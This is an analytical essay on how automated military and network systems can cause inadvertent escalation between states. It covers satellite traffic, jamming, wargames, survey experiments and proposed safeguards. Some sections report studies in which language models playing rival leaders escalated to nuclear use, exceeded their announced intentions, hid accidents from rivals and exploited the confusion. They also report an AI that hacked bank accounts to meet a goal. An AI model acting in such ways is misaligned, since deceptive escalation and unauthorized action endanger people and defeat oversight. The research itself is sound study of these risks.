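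A single satellite network can give way to all other satellites, but if a second network does the same, the two need a rule for which one moves. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that the Chinese company SpaceSail plans a network of more than 10,000 satellites.

Many operators do not announce their manoeuvres. According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites it encountered in 2026 shared their data. Sayers reports that Chinese and Russian organizations stood out among those withholding it, although some American, European and Japanese ones do too. Operators of reconnaissance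 satellites have an obvious motive, because people on the ground can use a published path to work out when to hide things.

Automatic manoeuvres near such satellites have become routine. SpaceX's list of objects Starlink avoids most often includes Yaogan-36 04C, one of a series that Western analysts believe China uses for military reconnaissance. Starlink satellites moved 1,057 times in six months to avoid it, about six times a day, apparently without public protest from China.

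### China's complaint about Starlink

In a formal diplomatic message, *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021*, China's mission to the United Nations in Vienna complained to the Secretary-General that Starlink satellites had twice endangered astronauts on the Chinese space station that year. The station was orbiting at about 390 kilometres. Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 kilometres to 382 in May and June, and the station moved to avoid it on 1 July. On 21 October the station moved again because Starlink-2305 was manoeuvring continuously and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown".

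The US mission replied in its *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, and would have warned China if it had. The mission also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact the command or SpaceX before complaining. China's foreign ministry answered that the United States was in no position to set collision thresholds by itself, according to Space War's *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (2022).

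Both governments may have calculated correctly. An analyst who knows a satellite's plan works with a much smaller tracking error than one who doesn't, and the table above shows how much their results can differ. A government with astronauts aboard may also accept less risk. Breaking Defense (2022) found that nobody had released the distances, and that the United States had no national threshold for when a satellite should move and no rule about which of two working satellites should move. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that states do not always agree on what is safe, and that collision avoidance has to allow for this.

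It is not public whether software or people chose the two satellites' paths. Starlink-1095's slow descent looks like a planned removal from service. The South China Morning Post's *SpaceX Starlink satellites twice came too close, China tells UN chief* pointed out that Starlink satellites can change orbit autonomously, which might explain why China could not work out what Starlink-2305 was doing.

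Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China’s sensibility* (2021) cites Chinese experts who could not rule out that SpaceX was testing China's ability to respond in space. Jervis's hypothesis that people see harm as intended would predict this suspicion. The Chinese government was more careful. It waited five months after the first encounter to complain, alleged no hostile intent, and cited a treaty that makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Under that treaty, Washington could not have dismissed the complaint by blaming SpaceX's software.

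Direct contact has improved since then. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that NASA used to send China notes asking it to hold still while NASA's satellite moved, and often got no reply. Once, a Chinese satellite moved anyway. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* recounts that on 1 October 2025 China's space agency contacted NASA for the first time to ask it to hold still while China's satellite moved. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* adds that American law prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies. Companies have also been in contact. Jiemian's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* describes an exchange between SpaceX and the Chinese launch company CAS Space over satellites launched that December. A SpaceX executive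 welcomed CAS Space's engagement and hoped for better coordination of future launches.

These contacts still depend on finding someone who answers. An Amazon manager told the Sydney conference that his company had contact details for only half of the roughly 1,500 satellites crossing its orbits. When it telephoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. In another case, a Chinese operator ignored repeated messages, and an American operator had to ask the UN's space office for help. The Chinese satellite then moved, according to SpaceNews' *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination*.

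All of this happened in peacetime. During the naval standoff, A's operator might need a general's permission to reply to B's operator, and B might suspect that a request not to manoeuvre was meant to keep a target in place.

### Approaching to inspect, repair or attack

Some satellites approach others on purpose. To refuel or repair a satellite, a spacecraft has to match its orbit, close in slowly and hold position beside it. A spy satellite does the same to photograph its target or listen to its signals, and an attacker could do it to grab, push or jam the target from close range. The movements may be identical until the last few metres, so an observer cannot tell from tracking data alone whether a spacecraft is approaching to repair a satellite or to attack it.

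In November 2026 China flew its satellites Shiyan-32 02 and 03 in close formation for an extended period. Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026) interprets this as practice in keeping two satellites together on demand, which is needed to inspect, shadow, service or engage another object. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated approaches by Chinese satellites to others in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Russia's Luch satellites and American inspection satellites have also approached other countries' satellites there.

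Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* lists Japan, France, India and Germany as planning or building satellites to protect other satellites. The security dilemma applies here too, because a bodyguard satellite that moves to block an inspection satellite also approaches it. If both had rules for responding to an approach, each could trigger the other's response, as Deeks's underwater fleets did.

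How much a guard satellite must do without instructions depends on how often its operators can contact it. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and stays in view of a given ground station for perhaps ten minutes. An intruder closing at one metre a second takes almost three hours to cover 10 kilometres, so an operator with several stations would probably have time to send an instruction. At ten metres a second, the intruder takes 17 minutes, and the guard satellite may have to follow stored rules.

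A's officials would then not learn what their guard had done until the next contact, possibly after B had seen it on radar. B could demand an explanation before anyone in A knew that the guard had acted. Relay satellites shorten the gaps in contact, but an enemy can jam them, and a designer might reasonably program a guard to act more defensively when it loses contact.

An autonomous approach to another satellite can also go wrong without any interference from an opponent. In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft, which could not receive commands from the ground, misjudged its position and speed and bumped into the satellite it was supposed to approach. The target was American and kept working. If it had belonged to a rival in a crisis, NASA would have had to explain a collision it could not have prevented once the approach began.

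### Jamming, dazzling and solar storms

A government can also interrupt a satellite's work from a distance. A jammer transmits noise on the satellite's frequency, either at the satellite or at receivers on the ground. A dazzling laser floods a satellite's camera with light. Specialists call both effects reversible because they should stop when the operator turns the device off. But at higher power a laser can burn the sensor, so an operator who miscalculates may do permanent damage.

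Reversible methods appeal to governments partly because destructive ones leave debris in orbit. *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), by the American research group Secure World Foundation, reports that anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. It also notes that France and Germany are interested in lasers for non-destructive use. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that the foundation counts 13 countries that have or want some means of attacking satellites, and that it finds jamming of GPS and similar signals is rising. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) says China may have launched an experimental satellite to practise jamming in geosynchronous orbit.

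These assessments of what countries can do provide little evidence of how much armed forces leave to software. But automating a jammer on the ground would not be difficult. Reconnaissance satellites pass overhead at predictable times, so a timer could start the jammer whenever one came over a base.

The victim of jamming or dazzling sees only that data have stopped or become unusable. A failing amplifier, a badly pointed antenna or a transmitter accidentally using the wrong frequency can have the same effect. So can space weather, such as solar radio bursts that drown out signals or charged particles from the Sun that disrupt electronics.

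Engineers can often find the cause by comparing satellites. A solar radio burst disturbs receivers across the sunlit side of the Earth, while a fault usually affects only one satellite. Jamming tends to recur over the same place. But these comparisons take time and require data from other operators, some of them military. After the first interrupted pass over B's coast, A's engineers would have no pattern to examine.

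On 23 May 1967, radio interference disrupted all three sites of the American radar network that watched for Soviet missiles. Commanders regarded jamming these radars as a possible act of war, and the Air Force began preparing aircraft. Delores Knipp and colleagues, who reconstructed the episode in 2016, credit a recently expanded solar forecasting service with identifying a solar flare as the cause in time. People still had time to doubt the warning, as they did in Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

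### Satellites that serve conventional and nuclear forces

Interference is most dangerous when the satellite also helps to control nuclear weapons or warn of their use. Acton makes this argument in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), with the example of satellites that detect missile launches by their heat. American forces rely on them to warn of a nuclear attack, but in a conventional war they would also help missile defences to intercept non-nuclear missiles, so an enemy would have a good military reason to blind them. A government planning a nuclear strike would have reason to blind them too, so Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

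Washington might disperse its nuclear forces or threaten to use them in order to protect its remaining satellites. The enemy could then mistake these precautions for preparations for a nuclear attack. Acton applies the same reasoning to communications satellites that carry orders to both conventional and nuclear forces.

An attacker may be about as likely to blind a satellite in a conventional campaign as before a nuclear strike, in which case the blinding would be poor evidence of which is happening. But if being unprepared for a nuclear strike would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless alert, the earlier rule for deciding when to respond favours raising the alert whenever the probability of a strike is above about 0.1%.

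Acton writes mostly about attacks that somebody orders, but an automatic rule could cause the same misunderstanding. An officer who programs a jammer to disrupt any satellite carrying enemy military traffic may only want to protect ships. The officer cannot exempt satellites that also carry nuclear orders without knowing which ones do, and the enemy has reasons to keep that secret.

In 2018 the US government declared that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on its nuclear warning or command systems. Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, may add to other states' worries. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects them to view the system's space-based layer as a threat and a possible anti-satellite weapon.

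### Spare satellites and past restraint

Redundancy is probably the best answer to Acton's argument. If a country has warning sensors in several orbits as well as radars on the ground, it can lose one satellite without losing its warning, and use the remaining sensors to check what happened. In Ellsberg's terms, being struck first becomes less disastrous, so the country can tolerate more suspicion before it acts. Large constellations are even more redundant, so jamming ten of Starlink's more than 11,000 satellites would achieve very little.

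Having many satellites does not protect a network against a fault they all share. On 24 July 2025, a failure in SpaceX's software took Starlink down around the world for about two and a half hours, including terminals that Ukrainian troops were using at the front. The troops had good reason to suspect Russia, but SpaceX attributed the outage to its software the same day. A military operator might have taken longer to disclose the cause. Commercial networks that armies depend on may also attract attacks, and CSIS asks whether governments increasingly see them as legitimate targets.

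The record so far is somewhat reassuring. No state is known to have destroyed another state's satellite, and years of jamming have not led to a war. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's commercial KA-SAT satellite network. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine, and operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments publicly blamed Russia in May but did not respond with force.

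Governments could wait because the turbines kept turning and no country's nuclear forces depended on the modems. They have no experience of losing a nuclear-warning satellite during a war with another nuclear power.

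## What wargames, survey experiments and simulations show

Governments have little experience with crises like the one between A and B, so researchers create artificial ones. In a wargame, people play officials and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. In a survey experiment, respondents read versions of a story that differ in one or two details, and researchers compare their answers. More recently, researchers have had language models play national leaders.

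None of the main studies directly tests an automated non-lethal response. A direct test would put some players in B's position after A's software had cut the link, put others there after A's ministers had ordered the same cut, and compare what the two groups did. Several studies test parts of this.

### Autonomous weapons in two wargames

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and her RAND colleagues describe a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also put their systems on different autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment.

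The second finding could matter for A and B. If governments come to treat a switch to automatic as a threat, an operator who switches as a precaution will seem to be threatening someone. But a software setting is hard to see from outside, so B might also miss a threat that A intended.

A single exploratory game can reveal a way for crises to escalate that planners had missed, but not how often they would escalate that way. It is also hard to say how much of the escalation was due to speed, because there were no matching games with slower systems. The game concerned conventional military conflict, so it is more relevant to Deeks's underwater fleets than to a program that trips a breaker.

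*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a newer game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. Keating and a group of political staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. American and Chinese ships were crowding the waters around Taiwan, and a naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. The team agreed, but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the soldiers aboard. The two countries came close to war.

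The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence that human control fails. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a person in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became, even though the organisers had assured them the system was reliable. They would probably have been less strict about software that only blocks traffic, since people don't expect blocked traffic to kill anyone.

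In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, national security professionals responded more mildly when the aircraft they lost was a drone, which suggests that B might tolerate damage to a computer or an uncrewed satellite. But B has to respond to something a machine did, which those games did not test.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reaches a less alarming conclusion about escalation than RAND. It finds that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how much escalation risk people perceive, but does change which responses they choose.

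### How people respond to cyberattacks

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about a hypothetical attack on a US power plant. Schneider's 2018 slides for the research company NSI list nine versions, in which the attack is cyber, conventional or nuclear and causes economic damage in some cases and deaths in others. The results, published in 2019, showed that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper, finds the reason unclear, because people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways.

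Public support for retaliation still depends on the harm an attack causes, though not in proportion. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which respondents chose the harshest retaliation for attacks that killed many people. They treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, by Kreps and Das, finds that American deaths from a cyberattack sharply raise support for retaliatory airstrikes. If hospital patients in B died during an outage caused by A's software, the public in B could therefore be much less patient than it usually is after a cyber incident.

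*Responding to Uncertainty* argues that the covertness of an attack affects support for retaliation more than its type or its effects do. Covertness here means how surely and how soon the victim knows who attacked. This suggests more support for retaliation against A when its program cuts a link at A's own end, because B knows at once where the cut was made and is unsure only whether anyone meant it. The experiment tested doubts about who was responsible, and people may be less forgiving when they know who did it but not why.

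Wargame players have also tended to be cautious about cyber operations. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players acting for Beijing seemed to prefer intelligence gathering and diplomatic lobbying to offensive cyber operations. Similarly, in a survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred escalatory options. In survey experiments that Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano published in 2019, respondents facing a militarized crisis could choose from a wide range of responses, and more often than not they used the cyber options to de-escalate.

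These results fit the restraint seen in real cyber conflict, and they are mildly encouraging about how people in B would respond to an automatic act by A. They are much weaker evidence of what B's software would do, because the restraint came from people choosing how to respond. According to Schneider's slides, wargames had provided no evidence that cyber operations work as signals, partly because players found it hard to connect an act with its effect. So if B responded mildly to the outage, A might not realise that B was holding back.

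### A weakness in the nuclear command network

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and just over half were senior professionals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

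The researchers varied whether each team had a cyber tool that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also varied whether the team learned that the neighbour had such a tool to use against it. Some teams had one of these conditions, some had both and some had neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
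|---|---|---|
| Had the tool only | 41% | 21% |
| Had the tool and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The game did not support the common fear that a state worried about its command network will strike before it loses control. In the first scenario, about 60% of the players who were vulnerable and had no tool said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Having the tool seems to have been more dangerous than being vulnerable, apparently because it made teams overconfident.

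The evidence on nuclear use is stronger than the evidence on alerts. If the teams were split evenly, each group had about 29, and the gap in alerts between 41% and 28% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. Only about nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had the tool. If the tool made no difference, the probability that every team using nuclear weapons had it would be at most about 1 in 500.

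Using the tool disables communications but kills nobody. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the tool used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30% of the teams without it still included such an attack in their plans. Many players considered using the tool less escalatory than other options. Acton's argument about warning satellites suggests that the neighbour might instead see it as the start of a nuclear strike. The game could not test this because no opponent reacted to the teams' plans.

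Teams also often combined the cyber tool with other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the cyber tool alone, 19 planned to combine it with attacks by other means, and four planned to use only other means.

The game's evidence on automation comes from the vulnerable teams' written plans. Many of these teams proposed passing launch authority to lower commanders or to machines so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One team planned to have its commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the neighbour so. Under that rule, a defensive program could trigger a nuclear strike if it mistakenly followed an intruder into that network and disabled something there.

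This seems to contradict the Hoover game, in which every group kept a person in charge of firing. The players' fears may explain the difference. The Hoover players could expect to be able to give an order when the time came, but Schneider's vulnerable teams feared that they would not, so they gave the order in advance. If so, leaders will be most willing to automate when they think they are about to lose control anyway, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

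Some of the teams also hoped that automation would deter the neighbour. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites later survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public. The experiments suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system would carry them out, though the effect appeared only in limited circumstances. A threat to cut off electricity may work differently.

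### Blaming the machine

Whether people accept A's excuse depends partly on how they divide blame between a machine and its owner. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and how far each had caused the outcome. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned the system's autonomy.

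This looks helpful to A, whose ministers also gave a broad instruction (protect the grid) and left the method to software. But the participants knew from the story what the user had asked for, while B would have only A's word for it. They were also bystanders, and may have been more generous than victims would be.

Other recent experiments concern a country's own machines. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three surveys of the US public. They varied how much autonomy a system had and examined, among other things, how much people blame the drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public to study whether people rely too much on an algorithm's recommendations or distrust them too soon. Both studies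 could help A decide whether to install a system and how to supervise it. Research on how B judges a rival's machine has been slower to develop. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, noted how little work there was on whether AI affects military decisions at all.

### Language models as heads of state

The first widely discussed simulations with language models date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. In a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, one model played all the countries in each game. Discover's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack* lists ChatGPT-3.5 and 4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 among those tested. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons.

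*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. A December 2023 game at George Mason University had the opposite result. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports that in the game's simulated Taiwan crisis, the human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. That was one game, so it may only show how much the result depends on the set-up.

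Payne's February 2026 study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In each of 21 games, totalling 329 turns, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

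Deadlines changed the results a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of its eight games with a time limit. It was restrained while there was always another turn and became much more aggressive when it was about to lose for good. Payne infers that testing a model in one time frame may not reveal how it behaves in another. (Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the story.)

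### Accidents that no model admitted

In Payne's study, whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. When this happened, the simulation told that model afterwards that the change was an accident, but showed its rival only the more severe action.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged the models to consider explaining, but no model told its rival that an act was unintended, and the rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate. Some models tried to benefit from the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

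Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. It resembles Jervis's hypothesis that people assume harm is intended. But the rivals may have been reasoning well, because the models often deliberately went further than they had announced. When Claude chose a moderately severe action, it exceeded its announcement 70% of the time, whereas the chance of an accident was never above 15%. A rival that saw such a jump was probably right to think it was deliberate. B's suspicion in the Bayes example likewise depended on how often outages had innocent causes.

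The rules also help explain why the models gave no explanation. A side gained territory by escalating further than its rival, so a reputation for recklessness was useful. But a government that had accidentally blacked out part of a neighbouring country would usually gain more by explaining that it was an accident.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, focuses on the accident rule. In two of the three cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe (though still extreme) step, and the rule raised it to all-out war. The frequency of all-out war therefore depends heavily on a probability the designer picked.

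These models had a different job from the software that cut A's link. They competed with a rival over territory and decided how a state should fight a crisis. A relay does neither, and an agent defending a network could cause a crisis but would not decide how the state should fight it. Payne's results are more relevant to what happens next, if officials in B ask a language model what the outage means. A model that interprets accidents as deliberate could add to their suspicion, and the officials might not recognise this tendency.

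### Why the model results disagree

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) began with a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players set their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

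League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the escalation in earlier studies may have come from the games' objectives rather than the models. They say they can't prove this because they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the objectives or the way players chose moves might explain the result. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying these two factors separately. Until someone does this, Payne's 95% is best treated as a result about his game as well as the models.

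More runs would not fix every problem. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which adds the same error to every weighing. Models may also repeat history when they seem to be making decisions. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on accounts of the Cold War might repeat what leaders did then, even in a crisis that began with a faulty router.

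The 95% is not directly comparable with the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider's second scenario. The models do look more willing to use them, but Schneider's teams each wrote a single plan for that scenario, whereas Payne's models could play for up to 40 turns under rules that rewarded escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks that games between models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. It uses more concrete scenarios and gives the model military doctrine and historical cases, but aims to explore possibilities, not to predict.

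### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a machine that acts without approval, an action not designed to hurt anyone, and another side that can respond. Each of the main studies lacks at least one of these.

| Study | Did a machine act without approval? | Was the act non-lethal? | Could another side respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Yes | Not tested separately | Yes |
| Hoover game, as Keating describes it | Yes, in a scripted malfunction | No | Yes |
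| Kreps and Schneider | No | In some versions | No, survey only |
| Schneider and colleagues | No, but some teams planned for it | Yes, for the cyber tool | No |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* | Yes | Yes | No, survey only |
| Payne | No, but accidents changed some acts | No | Yes |

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Every participant would take B's position and see the same outage during the same naval standoff. Only some would know beforehand that A's grid had software that could cut the link. Some would receive an explanation from A within minutes, others after a day, and the rest not at all. Researchers could then compare how many in each group retaliated, and repeat the experiment with a scenario in which the outage killed someone.

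The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. Suppose 30% of players would retaliate without an explanation and 20% with one. Researchers would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A survey would need about 580 people for this single comparison. A wargame in which teams of five make each decision would need about 2,900, five times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years.

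Survey responses may not predict what people do in a more realistic setting. When researchers studied low-yield nuclear weapons with both a survey and a wargame, the weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Participants in either kind of study also know that the crisis won't affect them. Real leaders might be more careful because the danger is real, or less careful because they are frightened and short of sleep, and adding participants can't show which.

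## Limits, warning channels and agreements that could prevent escalation

Proposals for preventing escalation apply to different steps of a crisis. Designers can limit what a system does automatically and slow any exchange that follows. Notices and hotlines help the rival government interpret the action correctly, while agreements and law affect how it responds. There is little public evidence of rival governments trying these measures on automated systems, so the best available test is to apply each proposal to a real or hypothetical case that went wrong.

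### What the software may do by itself

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles for defences that act at machine speed. An operator should define in advance what its system may do without approval (the "autonomy envelope"). The system should involve a person when it reaches certain thresholds and keep records that outsiders can check. The operator should also coordinate with neighbours its actions may affect.

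An envelope would list permitted actions, such as isolating part of a network or slowing suspicious traffic. It would also list equipment that the system may alter only in an emergency, such as protection relays. Each automatic action would expire after a set time unless a person renewed it, and the system would switch to a safe state if its sensors failed.

An envelope alone would not have kept the data link between A and B open, because cutting a connection at A's own end is a typical permitted action that touches no relay and that A can undo. Such a cut would also be allowed under a proposal by Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, in an article for CEPA. Baldoni would let companies take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, within limits that governments set beforehand, but would require government authorization before anyone enters infrastructure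 abroad. This is a good rule for strike-back programs and would have protected the Russian hospital in Snowden's warning, but it doesn't cover an action at home that leaves a control room across the border without data.

The thresholds do catch that case. In the paper's rule, a system has to stop acting freely if any one of these conditions holds:

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

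Here t probably means the time the system has been acting alone, externality means the effect on outsiders, and the symbols on the right are limits that people set. The paper's example triggers include actions that affect another organization's systems or the connections between grids. So A's program would have had to refer the decision to a person, or switch to a mode with less authority, however high its confidence that the commands were malicious.

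The rule works only if the program has information about who depends on each connection. A's engineers would know about a link to B's control room, but the bank in the earlier example knew nothing about the power station. Designers should therefore assume that the effect on outsiders is large for an unfamiliar machine abroad.

### The objection that approval comes too late

An engineer's approval takes minutes, and the malicious commands may open A's breakers while A's program waits for it.

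A designer can answer much of this objection by dividing the response. The program could immediately block commands arriving over the link, keep sending A's readings to B, and ask a person only before stopping the readings. Engineers already use one-way gateways, which let data leave a network but physically prevent any from entering. A gateway like this would have kept B's screen from going blank. But A would have to install it before the crisis, and an intruder who already controlled A's sensors could use it to send B false readings.

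Approval would also not be a useful check if officials received too many requests. About 1% of the alarms from the hypothetical detector described earlier were real, so an official asked to approve 100 responses abroad would find about one real attack among them. After a few dozen false alarms, the official would probably refuse out of habit, or approve out of habit as the Patriot crews did. It makes more sense to require approval for a few serious effects abroad, and only after reliable alarms.

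The official also needs to see the evidence. People approved every step towards boarding the Chinese ship, and they stopped only when somebody checked where the report had come from.

### Slowing a loop, and stopping one

A government can slow an exchange between two programs without its rival's consent by limiting how often its own program acts. In the earlier model, severity rose tenfold in about 30 rounds, or half a minute. If A's program could take only one new action against B's traffic every ten minutes, B's program would have nothing new to respond to in between, and the same rise would take about five hours.

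A cap also works if only one side adopts it. If A's filter never blocks more than 20% of B's traffic without approval, and B responds with 0.9 times the severity of A's last act, B's filter blocks at most 18% of A's traffic.

An attacker who discovered these limits could use up A's allowance with a feint and then launch the real attack. The limits should therefore apply only to effects on outsiders, so that the program can still isolate A's own machines as fast as it can.

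A circuit breaker goes further and stops both sides. The Chicago exchange imposed one in 2010. No authority can do so in a war, but A and B could give their programs the same rule. For example, after two automatic acts against each other within an hour, both programs would stop acting across the border and alert their operators.

In Deeks's underwater case, this rule would have ended the exchange after the sonar and the jamming. A three-act limit would have taken effect only after the warning shots, and navies are unlikely to promise not to return fire. A breaker between armed rivals has to trip while the acts are still mild enough for both sides to tolerate.

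### Records and notices that a rival can check

Cryptography could make A's logs harder to alter and safer to show to B. Each entry can include a short fingerprint computed from everything before it, so changing one entry changes every later fingerprint. If A deposits the latest fingerprint with a neutral country every minute, it cannot rewrite the log afterwards without causing a mismatch. The fingerprints do not reveal the entries' contents, and A can later show B only the entries from the minute when the link went down.

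Yazdinejad and colleagues call for protected logs of this kind that record which software version was running and how each event led to each action. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) discusses a related proposal to give AI agents cryptographic identities, so that others can verify whether a person or an autonomous system was acting.

With both measures in place, A could no longer invent an alarm afterwards to excuse a cut that a minister had ordered. Neither measure would prove that A was innocent, however, because A's leaders could have arranged for someone to send the malicious commands recorded in the log.

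A program can send a notice within a second of closing a link, days before investigators could finish studying the logs. The notice could inform B's control room that the link closed automatically at 14:02 because of suspicious commands and will reopen at 15:02 unless a person decides otherwise. A hostile government could send the same message, but B can check whether the link reopens at 15:02. B also has some reason to believe a neighbour's notices in a crisis if that neighbour's notices about peacetime faults have been accurate for years.

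### The United Nations' list of whom to call

Most states have no automatic notices and rely on officials to contact each other. The UN keeps a directory for this purpose, in which each participating state names a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents. According to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), states agreed to create the directory in 2022, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with 92 members. Russia puts the membership at 125 in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (automatic transcript, 23 July 2026).

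The UN tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. That is reasonable for a ransomware investigation, but during a naval standoff B's leaders would want an answer within a few hours.

States have also not agreed on a standard form for messages. The UN's disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025, and Thailand has suggested adding how urgent and confidential a request is. The form could also easily include whether a person or a program took the action, though a government would not always know this in the first hour.

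The record of the directory's use consists mostly of complaints. Russia said that certain governments ignore its requests for political reasons, that some of the listed contacts lack the authority to help, and that others are "dead". Australia warned against overwhelming small states with requests, and Nauru explained that the same few people often handle its cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy. South Africa encouraged states to share success stories, which suggests that few are public.

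The day before, according to the United Nations transcript, Britain said that a state may decide not to use the directory if malicious activity is clearly part of a deliberate state campaign. This is understandable, but B would be most likely to think A's cut was deliberate in the very situation where asking A could correct the mistake.

Practice may help. The UN ran a first simulation for the contacts in March 2025, and Canada expected a second in autumn 2026.

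### A permanent forum with old disagreements

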